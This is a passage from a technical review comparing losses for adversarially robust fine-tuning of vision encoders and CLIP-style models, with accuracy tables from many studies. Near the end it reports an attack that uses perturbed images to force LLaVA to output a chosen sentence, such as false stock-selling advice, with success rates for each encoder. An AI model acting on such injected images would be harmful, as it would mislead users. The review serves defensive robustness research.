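The other study, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, ICCV 2025), compares seven self-supervised ImageNet models with a supervised one. All are public models with ordinary, non-adversarial training. With frozen ResNet-50 encoders tested on several new datasets, the supervised model averaged 74.6% accuracy on clean images and 31.2% over a range of attacks. All seven self-supervised models did better under attack, averaging 32.4% to 40.3%. MoCo v3 and SimCLR both use contrastive losses, but MoCo v3 ranked first of the seven and SimCLR sixth.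 Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the self-supervised and supervised models.

These averages include many weaker attacks, so they don't measure robustness in the sense used for adversarially trained models. Ghofrani and Jamshidi found that an ordinarily trained SimCLR encoder had 86.65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.13% under PGD at 4/255. The ranking also isn't stable. When Çağatan and colleagues used a single-step attack on linear heads for CIFAR-10, the supervised model was the most robust of the eight, at 42.8% accuracy. SimCLR, the best self-supervised model, reached 37.9%.

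## Does the loss still matter when the whole network is fine-tuned?

The fine-tuning loss can matter a great deal when the encoder had ordinary pretraining. A network fine-tuned with adversarial cross-entropy then sometimes barely learns the new task, and TRADES seems to fail less often. When the encoder is already robust, the evidence for TRADES is mixed, and it can lower clean accuracy by several points. The pretraining loss may matter less when the whole network is fine-tuned. Kornblith and colleagues found that, in ordinary training, full fine-tuning erases most of the differences between pretraining losses.

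### Forty encoders and two losses

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* is the broadest comparison of fine-tuning losses. It covers 40 pretrained encoders with 5 to 90 million weights, and six small datasets with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. The researchers adapted every encoder to every dataset with adversarial cross-entropy and with TRADES. They used each loss in three ways: full fine-tuning for 50 passes, full fine-tuning for 5 passes, and linear probing for 50 passes. This gave 1,440 configurations, all trained on adversarial examples at 4/255.

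The benchmark used an unusual version of TRADES. It set β to 1 instead of 6, which *SORA* (2026) gives as the recommended value for CIFAR-10, and its attacks maximized cross-entropy instead of the KL penalty. Using the same attack for both losses isolates the effect of the loss, but the low β puts less weight on robustness than usual.

The tests used clean images, images with common corruptions such as blur or noise, and images attacked with AutoAttack in three norms. They apparently applied only one of AutoAttack's four attacks to each image, so the scores aren't comparable with standard AutoAttack figures. The main ranking score is the Borda score. All 80 combinations of encoder and loss are ranked on each of the 30 pairs of dataset and test, and each combination gets a point for every place above last.

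After 50 passes of full fine-tuning, TRADES took the top ten places. It ranked above adversarial cross-entropy on 17 of the 18 encoders labelled large, 11 of the 15 labelled medium and 3 of the 7 labelled small. Averaged over all encoders, datasets and tests, accuracy was about 42% with TRADES and 34% with cross-entropy. This gap is much larger than the one point of robust accuracy that usually separates the two losses when training starts from scratch, and it varies widely between encoders.

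| Encoder | Pretraining | Adversarial cross-entropy | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt base (convolutional) | Ordinary, ImageNet-22k | 53.3% | 66.0% |
| ConvNeXt tiny | Ordinary, ImageNet-1k | 47.3% | 52.0% |
| ConvNeXt tiny | Ordinary, ImageNet-22k then 1k | 29.9% | 55.0% |
| CoaT tiny (hybrid) | Ordinary, ImageNet-1k | 20.1% | 52.8% |
| DeiT small (attention-based) | Ordinary, ImageNet-1k | 28.0% | 22.9% |
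| ConvNeXt base | Robust, ImageNet-1k | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Robust, ImageNet-1k | 39.3% | 32.8% |

These averages mix clean and robust accuracy, so they don't show which of the two TRADES improved.

The benchmark describes the losses as equivalent for attention-based encoders (transformers), because their average ranking scores did not differ significantly. But that test compares two groups of networks without accounting for each encoder appearing in both. TRADES ranked higher on 15 of the 18 attention-based encoders, so "equivalent" is probably too strong. Its average lead was smaller on these encoders than on the others.

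### Why cross-entropy sometimes fails

The two ConvNeXt tiny encoders with standard pretraining differ only in their pretraining data, but the gap between the loss functions is 5 points for one and 25 for the other. The 25-point gap looks more like the result of a training run that went wrong than a trade-off.

A follow-up by an overlapping group, *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), shows how this can happen. The team fine-tuned ordinary encoders with adversarial cross-entropy for 50 passes. Without an attack, the networks began learning the new task immediately. With an attack at 4/255, a Swin transformer made almost no progress for about 10 passes on Caltech-256 (everyday objects), 25 on Cars and more than 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final clean accuracy.

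Their remedy changes the perturbation budget and keeps the loss unchanged. Training uses clean images for the first 12 passes, raises the budget steadily until pass 37, and then holds it at its full value. The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy under a ten-step, self-adjusting PGD attack at 4/255.

| Encoder and new task | Fixed budget: clean | Fixed budget: robust | Rising budget: clean | Rising budget: robust |
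|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Caltech-256 | 79.97% | 57.16% | 85.43% | 56.39% |
| Swin, Cars | 60.20% | 29.70% | 84.70% | 43.20% |
| Swin, Aircraft | 7.70% | 4.80% | 73.80% | 32.00% |
| ConvNeXt, Cars | 69.60% | 43.20% | 88.90% | 57.70% |
| ConvNeXt, Aircraft | 7.60% | 4.50% | 78.40% | 38.00% |

This suggests that TRADES may have done well in the benchmark because its clean cross-entropy term lets a network learn the task even while the attacked images are too hard. If so, its lead should be smaller on robust encoders, which cope better with attacked images from the start. Its lead in average accuracy was about 6 points on robust encoders, compared with 9 on ordinary ones, but there were only five robust encoders. Neither study tested the explanation directly by comparing TRADES with cross-entropy on a rising budget.

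### When robust pretraining wins

Robust encoders did best in the benchmark when fine-tuning could change little. They took the top four places after 5 passes of full fine-tuning and the top eight in linear probing. Each loss was ahead on some of these encoders. But the best average accuracy was only 20% after the short fine-tuning and 30% in linear probing, compared with 66% after the long fine-tuning.

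The ranking score can be misleading at such low levels. An EfficientNet with an average accuracy of about 3% ranked ninth in linear probing. A network that gives the same answer for almost every image is occasionally right, even under attack, which is enough to outrank networks whose accuracy drops to zero.

After 50 passes of full fine-tuning, the best robust encoder ranked ninth. But the eight encoders above it were all pretrained on datasets larger than ImageNet-1k, while the robust encoders were pretrained only on ImageNet-1k. The fairest comparison is between the two ConvNeXt base encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1k. When fine-tuned with TRADES, the robust one averaged 55.4% and the ordinary one 54.7%.

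Robust pretraining can still matter a lot for robust accuracy. When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a robust ConvNeXt on Aircraft at a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, it reached 78.3% clean and 62.0% robust accuracy. The ordinary ConvNeXt, fine-tuned with a rising budget, matched that clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 24 points lower.

### Does it help to switch losses?

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also suggests fine-tuning a robust encoder with a different loss than in pretraining. The five robust encoders and two losses give ten combinations. On five of the six datasets, the best combination switched losses (reported p = 0.041). On average, however, the combinations that switched were not significantly better than the rest (p = 0.42).

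All five robust encoders were pretrained with adversarial cross-entropy, so switching losses always meant fine-tuning with TRADES. The result could mean that switching helps or that TRADES is the better loss for fine-tuning. Results from the ordinary encoders favour the second explanation, because TRADES ranked higher on 27 of those 35 even though they had no robust loss to switch from. That is about the same share as the 4 out of 5 robust encoders.

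The p-value of 0.041 is also doubtful. It corresponds to a 40% chance that the best combination on a dataset is one that switched. Half of the ten combinations switched, so the chance should be 50%, which gives a p-value of 0.109. Encoders pretrained with TRADES and fine-tuned with cross-entropy would be needed to decide between the two explanations.

In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the same switch on a ResNet-50 that was also pretrained with adversarial cross-entropy. They fine-tuned the whole network on adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 8/255 and evaluated it with standard AutoAttack.

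| New task | Cross-entropy: clean | Cross-entropy: robust | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77% | 48.46% | 87.06% | 50.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48% | 23.47% | 62.76% | 26.40% |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90% | 43.85% | 69.70% | 43.39% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 65.74% | 22.82% | 58.92% | 22.21% |
| Dogs | 60.09% | 12.30% | 59.99% | 12.05% |

TRADES was more robust on the two CIFAR datasets and slightly less robust on the other three. It had lower clean accuracy on all five, by 4.5 points on average. The benchmark results are consistent with this, since ResNet-50, the architecture used here, was the only robust encoder on which cross-entropy ranked higher. Switching to TRADES is therefore not a safe default for a robust encoder.

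Other settings had effects at least as large. When only the weight decay changed, the cross-entropy network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 44.67% to 48.46%. The method in *TWINS* trains two copies of the network with shared weights, and one copy keeps normalising its features with averages from pretraining. Combined with cross-entropy, it averaged 74.4% clean and 31.4% robust accuracy over the five datasets, compared with 67.7% and 30.9% for plain TRADES.

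### Adding a contrastive term

Core-tuning adds a contrastive loss to fine-tuning. Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *Unleashing the Power of Contrastive Self-Supervised Visual Models via Contrast-Regularized Fine-Tuning*, designed it for encoders that had contrastive pretraining without labels. Such encoders spread the images of a class widely, and they argue that cross-entropy alone does too little to gather them. The loss is cross-entropy plus a weighted supervised contrastive loss, with three changes:

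1. It creates harder comparisons by blending features. A hard match is a blend of the least similar image from the same class and the most similar image from another class. A hard negative is a blend of the image itself and a random image from another class.
2. It multiplies the loss for each match by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the match's share of the total in the contrastive loss. A match with a share of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a share of 0.2 gets 0.8.
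3. It also trains the head on the blended features, with labels blended in the same proportions.

The test used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with clean and attacked images together. The encoder was a ResNet-50 with ordinary contrastive pretraining (MoCo v2), and the attack was ten-step PGD.

| Fine-tuning loss | 4/255: clean | 4/255: robust | 8/255: clean | 8/255: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
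| Cross-entropy, no attack in training | 94.70% | 12.28% | 94.70% | 4.57% |
| Adversarial cross-entropy | 91.99% | 75.82% | 92.79% | 69.27% |
| The same with a plain contrastive term | 93.79% | 79.75% | 93.38% | 70.70% |
| Core-tuning | 95.95% | 82.01% | 95.90% | 74.83% |

Core-tuning improved both measures and beat ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. The plain contrastive term accounted for 3.9 of the 6.2 points of robust accuracy gained at a perturbation size of 4/255, but only 1.4 of the 5.6 gained at 8/255. The rest came from the blending and weighting.

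The robust accuracies are too high to accept as reported. At 8/255, 74.83% would exceed the 73.71% that the RobustBench leader, Bartoldson and colleagues' network, reaches under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues used the same architecture with a robust encoder and adversarial cross-entropy, and measured 52.24% under ten-step PGD, 17 points below the cross-entropy baseline here. The attack used here was probably weak, because the network with no adversarial training kept 50.25% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and still had 46.82% at five times that budget. The contrastive term may well help, but its advantage needs to be tested with AutoAttack.

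### Penalties that help in one setting and not another

A different kind of penalty tries to stop fine-tuning from erasing robustness. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a robust CIFAR-100 encoder on clean CIFAR-10 images and penalised changes to its features:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\|g(x) - g_0(x)\|_2.$$

Here $g_0(x)$ is the original encoder's feature vector for the image and $g(x)$ is the current one. With almost no penalty, the network reached 89.07% clean accuracy but 0.61% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. With $\lambda = 0.005$, it reached 79.35% clean and 17.61% robust accuracy. The penalty was useful, since freezing the encoder had given the same robustness with 7 points less clean accuracy.

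The penalty stopped being useful once fine-tuning included an attack. Liu and colleagues added a similar penalty to adversarial cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 it improved neither clean nor robust accuracy, and on Caltech-256 it raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. They suspect that it kept the features too close to the old task. The network already learns robustness from the attack, so the penalty is less needed to preserve it.

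Single-step training shows a similar change. Networks trained from scratch on FGSM examples are weak against PGD. One remedy is GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the loss gradient pointing the same way throughout the allowed region around an image. It can add more than 10 points of robust accuracy. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a robust Swin transformer on Caltech-256 at 8/255 in four ways, from full fine-tuning to linear probing. GradAlign made training take 51% longer and left average robust accuracy under ten-step PGD unchanged at 53.68%.

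The robust starting point seems to make the extra term unnecessary. Across five datasets, fine-tuning the Swin transformer with plain FGSM instead of seven-step PGD lowered robust accuracy by only 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 at 8/255, and took a quarter of the time.

Which weights were updated had a much larger effect in these experiments, all of which used cross-entropy. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, full fine-tuning with PGD gave 65.28% clean accuracy and 20.2% under AutoAttack. Linear probing gave 88.02% and 26.3%, and training only the head and the network's bias terms gave 86.19% and 29.8%. Full fine-tuning did much better when adversarial linear probing had trained the head first, with clean accuracy rising to 86.15% and accuracy under PGD rising from 24.48% to 36.56%. Methods that preserve the encoder have an advantage on Dogs because its photographs come from ImageNet. On CIFAR-10,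 full fine-tuning did better than linear probing, with 60.08% accuracy under PGD compared with 35.19%.

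## Which loss makes an image-text model robust without harming it on new tasks?

Among losses that make an existing image-text model robust, FARE usually preserves the most clean accuracy on new tasks. It trains the model to give an attacked image nearly the same features as the original model gave the clean one. AdvFLYP, which matches attacked images with their captions, was much more robust than FARE in the one study that tested both, but lost a few more points of clean accuracy. Most of its lead over older methods seems to come from the captions, not from the loss alone. A model trained on attacked images throughout pretraining did better still, but it was also larger and had far more training data.

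### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into vectors of the same length, called embeddings. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web with a contrastive loss, so that each image's embedding ended up close to that of its own text. To classify an image, CLIP embeds a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the sentence with the highest cosine similarity to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples from the new dataset.

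CLIP uses sentence embeddings in place of a trained classification head, so it can be tested on a new task without further training. This tests transfer more directly than linear probing or fine-tuning, which both train on the new task and can add or remove robustness. Researchers typically fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on attacked images from one dataset, often ImageNet, and then test it unchanged on a dozen or more others.

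Ordinary CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a fairly small version, ViT-B/32, on 14 datasets. Its accuracy averaged 62.03% on clean images and 0.05% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Most robustness research on CLIP uses this attack budget, which lets the attacker change each colour intensity by at most one level. Robust accuracies for CLIP are therefore not comparable with those of CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255.

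### What each loss preserves

Let $g(x)$ be the image embedding from the encoder being trained, $g_0(x)$ the embedding from the original CLIP encoder, and $t_k$ the text embedding for class $k$. The losses below train only the image encoder and leave the text encoder fixed.

**TeCoA** (2023) is adversarial cross-entropy with text embeddings instead of a trained head:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\delta}\; -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(g(x+\delta), t_y)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(g(x+\delta), t_k)/\tau)}.$$

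Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to the sentence for dogs and 0.22 to the one for cats. With only these two classes and a temperature of 0.01, the correct class gets a probability of 99.97%. An attack that changes the similarities to 0.24 and 0.27 cuts the probability to 5% and raises the loss from almost zero to 3.05.

On ImageNet, the sum covers 1,000 class names, and TeCoA protects only the distinctions between them. If fine-tuning gives two models of hatchback the same embedding, the loss doesn't rise as long as both stay closest to the right ImageNet name. **PMG-AFT** (2024) adds two KL penalties to TeCoA. They keep the prediction for an attacked image close to the original CLIP's prediction for that image and to the current model's prediction for the clean image. This retains more of the original model's behaviour, but only behaviour that affects the 1,000 class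 probabilities.

**FARE** (2024) uses neither labels nor class names:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\delta}\; \|g(x+\delta) - g_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

The attacker moves the embedding as far as possible from the original, and training pulls it back. DeACL's second stage works in much the same way. The loss also limits changes on clean images, because the attacker may leave the image unchanged. If no allowed change to the image takes the embedding more than 0.2 from the original one, the clean embedding has moved by at most 0.2, and the clean and attacked embeddings are at most 0.4 apart. Any classifier that separated the original embeddings by a wide enough margin will still work, whatever its classes are. But training keeps these distances small only on the training images, and Nern and colleagues found that features can be much less stable on a new dataset.

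**AdvFLYP** (2026) returns to the loss that CLIP was pretrained with. For a batch of $N$ images with captions, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between attacked image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{AdvFLYP}} = \max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_i + b_i}{2}, \qquad a_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}, \qquad b_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}.$$

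In a batch of 256, $a_i$ is low when attacked image $i$ matches its own caption better than the other 255 captions, and $b_i$ is low when caption $i$ matches its own attacked image better than the other 255. The attack changes all the images together because each one affects the loss of the others. Xing and colleagues trained on a million image-text pairs from the web. Their full method adds a prediction penalty like the one in PMG-AFT, and a feature penalty. The feature penalty keeps the embedding of the attacked image close to both the current model's embedding of the clean image and the original CLIP's embedding of the same attacked image.

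**ΔCLIP**, the model from *Double Visual Defense*, uses almost the same contrastive loss throughout pretraining, so it has no existing image encoder to preserve. Wang and colleagues also added a captioning loss. They trained the model in three stages, from 112-pixel images with a two-step attack to 336-pixel images with a four-step attack. Training used about 5.76 billion images, counting repeats, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, while AdvFLYP ran on a single GPU.

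### Clean and robust accuracy at 1/255

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 with each loss. The older methods trained on ImageNet, which has slightly more images than the million web pairs. The table gives averages over 14 other datasets.

| Loss | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% |
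| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.84% | 37.74% |

FARE lost less than 3 points of clean accuracy, compared with almost 11 for TeCoA, but it was much less robust. AdvFLYP with both penalties beat TeCoA and PMG-AFT on both clean accuracy and robustness. The main figures for AdvFLYP, 35.61% without the penalties and 38.39% with them, are slightly higher than those for AutoAttack alone because they average AutoAttack with two weaker attacks.

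The same networks lose much of their robustness under a slightly larger attack. At 2/255, the full AdvFLYP method had 20.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, TeCoA 16.57% and FARE 3.42%. At 4/255, none exceeded 5%.

Another loss, TGA-ZSR, penalises changes in which parts of the image the model attends to. In the same experiments, it had 37.93% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, about as much as the full AdvFLYP method, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. However, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 28.89% under AutoAttack for TGA-ZSR after fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The different training data might explain part of this conflict, but while it remains unresolved, PGD results alone are weak evidence that this loss makes a model robust.

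### How robust is FARE?

FARE's clean accuracy is consistently high, but studies disagree about its robustness. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and found almost no difference in robustness between FARE and TeCoA. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) lists results from the TGA-ZSR paper for models fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet. All robust accuracies below are under AutoAttack, with the same budget in training and testing.

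| Study | Model and budget | TeCoA clean | TeCoA robust | FARE clean | FARE robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 51.35% | 32.17% | 59.45% | 20.97% |
| Naghavian and Tavassolipour | ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 44.15% | 27.23% | 60.39% | 20.30% |
| Dong and colleagues | ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 52.62% | 37.62% | 59.67% | 37.18% |
| Dong and colleagues | ViT-L, 1/255 | 66.39% | 38.43% | 67.71% | 39.62% |
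| Dong and colleagues | ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 37.67% | 12.96% | 37.95% | 13.43% |

The choice of test datasets can't explain the disagreement, because Xing and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both used 13 of the same datasets. On CIFAR-10, FARE kept 21.44% accuracy under PGD in one study and 65.03% in the other. The attacks also differed, since the unmodified CLIP, a public model, scored 0.77% in Xing and colleagues' study and 10.56% in Dong and colleagues', even though the second attack had twice as many steps. But that ten-point difference can't account for FARE's 44-point gap, so FARE's robustness probably also depends heavily on how it is trained.

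FARE's advantage on clean images can also nearly disappear. In the study by Dong and colleagues, it led TeCoA by only 0.3 points at an attack budget of 4/255. A large budget lets the attacker move an embedding farther, so keeping it in place may force the encoder to give up features that FARE would otherwise preserve.

### Pretraining with an attack from the start

Wang and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with larger TeCoA and FARE models (ViT-L/14) fine-tuned at 4/255. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset at 4/255 with the two self-adjusting versions of PGD from AutoAttack. The last two columns below show their average results across nine datasets other than ImageNet.

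| Model | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust | Nine others, clean | Nine others, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

TeCoA beats FARE on ImageNet by 4 points in clean accuracy and 7 in robust accuracy. On the other nine datasets, FARE leads by almost 9 points in clean accuracy and is about equally robust. Testing on ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, would therefore favour TeCoA even though it transfers worse.

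ΔCLIP keeps its clean accuracy on both and is more than twice as robust as the fine-tuned models on the nine other datasets. On Stanford Cars, its accuracy under attack was 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for FARE and 8.5% for TeCoA. On satellite images (EuroSAT), it was only 5.0%, less than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

ΔCLIP is larger and was trained on extra data, so it is again hard to tell how much the loss contributes. It also used bigger input images, and attacks of up to 8/255 in the last stage of training. Its loss closely resembles AdvFLYP's, so the amount of training could well explain more of the result than the loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models overfit to ImageNet, which fits the sharp drop from ImageNet to the other datasets.

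### The ranking depends on how close a task is to ImageNet

The averages over 14 datasets also hide large differences. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 for some of the datasets that Xing and colleagues used.

| Dataset | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE | AdvFLYP with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 59.96% | 62.42% | 36.39% | 59.88% |
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | 74.86% | 76.79% | 58.89% | 78.50% |
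| Cars | 11.83% | 14.48% | 5.93% | 24.61% |
| Flowers | 28.90% | 30.69% | 14.98% | 37.81% |
| Food | 25.25% | 29.86% | 15.13% | 37.53% |
| Aircraft | 4.50% | 4.65% | 1.08% | 5.73% |
| Satellite images | 13.11% | 12.83% | 5.55% | 11.46% |

AdvFLYP leads PMG-AFT by less than 2 points on STL-10, but by 10 on Cars and 7 on Flowers. PMG-AFT is ahead on Pets, even though telling breeds apart is as fine-grained a task as telling cars apart, probably because ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dogs but only a few kinds of car. The gap between the methods seems to depend on whether the fine-tuning labels already cover the distinctions in the new task, not on how fine those distinctions are.

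On ImageNet itself, PMG-AFT has higher robust accuracy than AdvFLYP, 37.17% to 29.47%. Its clean accuracy of 61.74% also exceeds the original CLIP's 59.75%. But AdvFLYP is ahead under ten-step PGD when the classes stay the same and the style of the images changes. It leads by 42.45% to 40.95% on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and by 10.72% to 9.61% on photographs of objects in unusual positions. PMG-AFT therefore seems to learn the look of ImageNet photographs as well as the class names.

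The methods rank differently on clean accuracy. On Cars, FARE scored 48.68%, AdvFLYP 48.10%, PMG-AFT 42.07% and TeCoA 34.12%, compared with 52.13% for the original CLIP. FARE and the full AdvFLYP method both preserved distinctions that ImageNet labels don't cover, but only AdvFLYP made many of them robust.

### Is it the loss or the captions?

AdvFLYP differs from PMG-AFT in its loss, images and text. Xing and colleagues also tested intermediate combinations, which help separate the effects of these three differences.

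| Images | Text | Loss | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class names | Cross-entropy with prediction penalty (PMG-AFT) | 33.89% |
| ImageNet | Class names | Contrastive with prediction penalty | 33.33% |
| ImageNet | Generated captions | Contrastive with both penalties | 36.93% |
| Web | Web captions | Contrastive with both penalties (AdvFLYP) | 37.74% |

Switching from cross-entropy to a contrastive loss on the same data slightly lowered robust accuracy. Without the penalties, the contrastive loss also did slightly worse, at 31.23% compared with 32.17% for TeCoA. One problem is that a contrastive loss treats every other text in the batch as wrong. A batch of 256 ImageNet images contains about 33 pairs from the same class on average, so the loss pushes some images away from their own class name.

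Most of the gain came from training on captions that an AI model wrote for each ImageNet image. For one photograph, the class label would name only a fish, while the caption describes a man in a brown beanie and green jacket holding a large carp by a river. To match the caption, the encoder has to keep more of the picture's content stable under attack. This version also added the feature penalty, but the penalty had almost no effect on robustness in other tests, so it probably explains little of the 3.6-point increase.

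Web images then raised the average by only 0.8 points, though they changed which tasks benefited. The version trained on captioned ImageNet images was 5 points more robust on Pets, and the one trained on web images was 5 points more robust on Cars and on scenes (SUN397). The loss still matters because cross-entropy over a fixed list of classes cannot use a different caption for each image. But switching to a contrastive loss while keeping the class names should bring no benefit.

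Zhang and colleagues' method, SAFT, also isolates the effect of the text. It keeps the TGA-ZSR loss but replaces the single sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", with five generated descriptions in both the attack and the training. They had noticed that an attack on the single sentence always lowered the image's similarity to that sentence, but lowered its similarity to richer descriptions in only 64.8% of cases. After fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, the descriptions raised robust accuracy on 15 other datasets from 31.50% to 35.35% under PGD, but only from 28.89% to 30.06% under AutoAttack. Better text therefore helps even with an older loss, though by less than the PGD results suggest.

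The images used for fine-tuning also affect clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning isn't adversarial. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean ImageNet images, its average accuracy on the 14 datasets fell from 62.03% to 60.46%. With 100,000 web image-text pairs, it was 62.14%. But TeCoA lowered accuracy by almost 11 points, so most of the drop comes from adversarial training rather than from ImageNet.

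### Penalties that keep the model close to the original

In AdvFLYP, the prediction penalty alone raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.94% to 37.40% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. The feature penalty alone raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 35.01%. With the feature penalty, AdvFLYP is 2 points behind FARE in clean accuracy and 14 points ahead in robust accuracy.

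The same penalties had different effects on TeCoA, where the prediction penalty improved both measures and the feature penalty helped only a little. Xing and colleagues suggest that attacks on noisy web pairs distort the embeddings more than attacks on ImageNet labels do, and that AdvFLYP therefore has a greater need for a penalty that keeps the embeddings from shifting. On 256 ImageNet images, an attack rotated the original CLIP's embeddings by an average of about 34 degrees. The average rotation was 6.8 degrees after AdvFLYP and 5.6 degrees with both penalties added.

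Keeping the text encoder fixed also helps preserve the original model. Training it along with the image encoder lowered clean accuracy by 2 points and robust accuracy by almost 4.

Naghavian and Tavassolipour also found that links to the original CLIP improve cross-entropy. They fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet and added two terms one at a time, testing with 100-step PGD at 1/255. The first is a KL penalty between the prediction on the attacked image and the original CLIP's prediction on the clean one:

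$$L_{\text{CA}} = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,p_{\text{clean}})\,(1 - p_{\text{adv},y}).$$

The weight $1 - p_{\text{adv},y}$ is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability on the attacked image. MART uses a similar weight, but computes it on the clean image. The second term keeps the model's embedding of an attacked image close to the original CLIP's embedding of the same image.

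| Loss | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 45.58% | 30.39% |
| With the weighted KL penalty | 51.50% | 33.64% |
| With the feature penalty as well | 53.65% | 34.92% |

Clean accuracy rose by 8 points in total and robust accuracy by 4.5, on the same images and labels. However, the experiment didn't include an unweighted KL penalty, so it supports keeping the model close to the original but doesn't show whether the weighting helps.

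A penalty can also stop cross-entropy from pulling every image of a class onto the same text embedding, which erases the differences between the images. Dong and colleagues use $|d(g(x+\delta), t_y) - \zeta|$, where $d$ is the distance in the curved space their method uses. The penalty is zero when the image lies at a fixed distance $\zeta$ from its class text, rather than when the two coincide. Adding it to a loss that already covered broader classes, such as "equine" for horses and zebras, raised clean accuracy from 59.27% to 62.35% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.59% to 42.18%. Unlike the image-text penalties in AdvFLYP, it doesn't use the original model, so a loss can limit the damage without copying CLIP.

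### Do the gains carry over to larger systems?

Many systems that describe images or answer questions about them use CLIP's image encoder. The main differences between losses also appear in these systems, at least for clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues built several versions of LLaVA, which connects an image encoder to a language model, and trained each with a different encoder. The caption score measures agreement with captions written by people, and the attacks used a budget of 4/255.

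| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 71.5% | 0.3% |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 61.8% | 31.3% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 66.4% | 30.5% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8% | 59.6% |

FARE again reduced performance on clean images less than TeCoA did. Under attack, it gave better captions but not better answers to questions. Both encoders made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture. On a test of such errors, where higher is better, LLaVA scored 85.9 with the original CLIP, 84.8 with ΔCLIP, 77.8 with FARE and 75.0 with TeCoA.

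The researchers also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as false advice to sell stocks. At 4/255, every attempt worked with the original CLIP and none worked with TeCoA or FARE. At 16/255, 26.7% of attempts worked with TeCoA and 65.0% with FARE. TeCoA still isn't necessarily the better choice, because its captions scored 65.2 under the weaker attack, compared with 80.4 for FARE. The researchers also suspect that TeCoA resists partly because its output depends less on the image.

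Adversarial training can make an image-text model more robust than a robust encoder alone does. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images with ΔCLIP as its encoder, accuracy on questions at 8/255 rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.5%. The same training failed completely with the original CLIP, so the encoder had to be robust first.

Dong and colleagues found a similar benefit in BLIP, another image-text system. Fine-tuning the whole system with FARE gave a caption score of 58.7 under PGD, compared with 54.3 when they replaced only the image encoder. Fine-tuning the whole system with TeCoA gave 57.8, so the choice of loss mattered less than how much of the system they trained. AdvFLYP's published tests cover only classification, so its advantage may not carry over to captioning.

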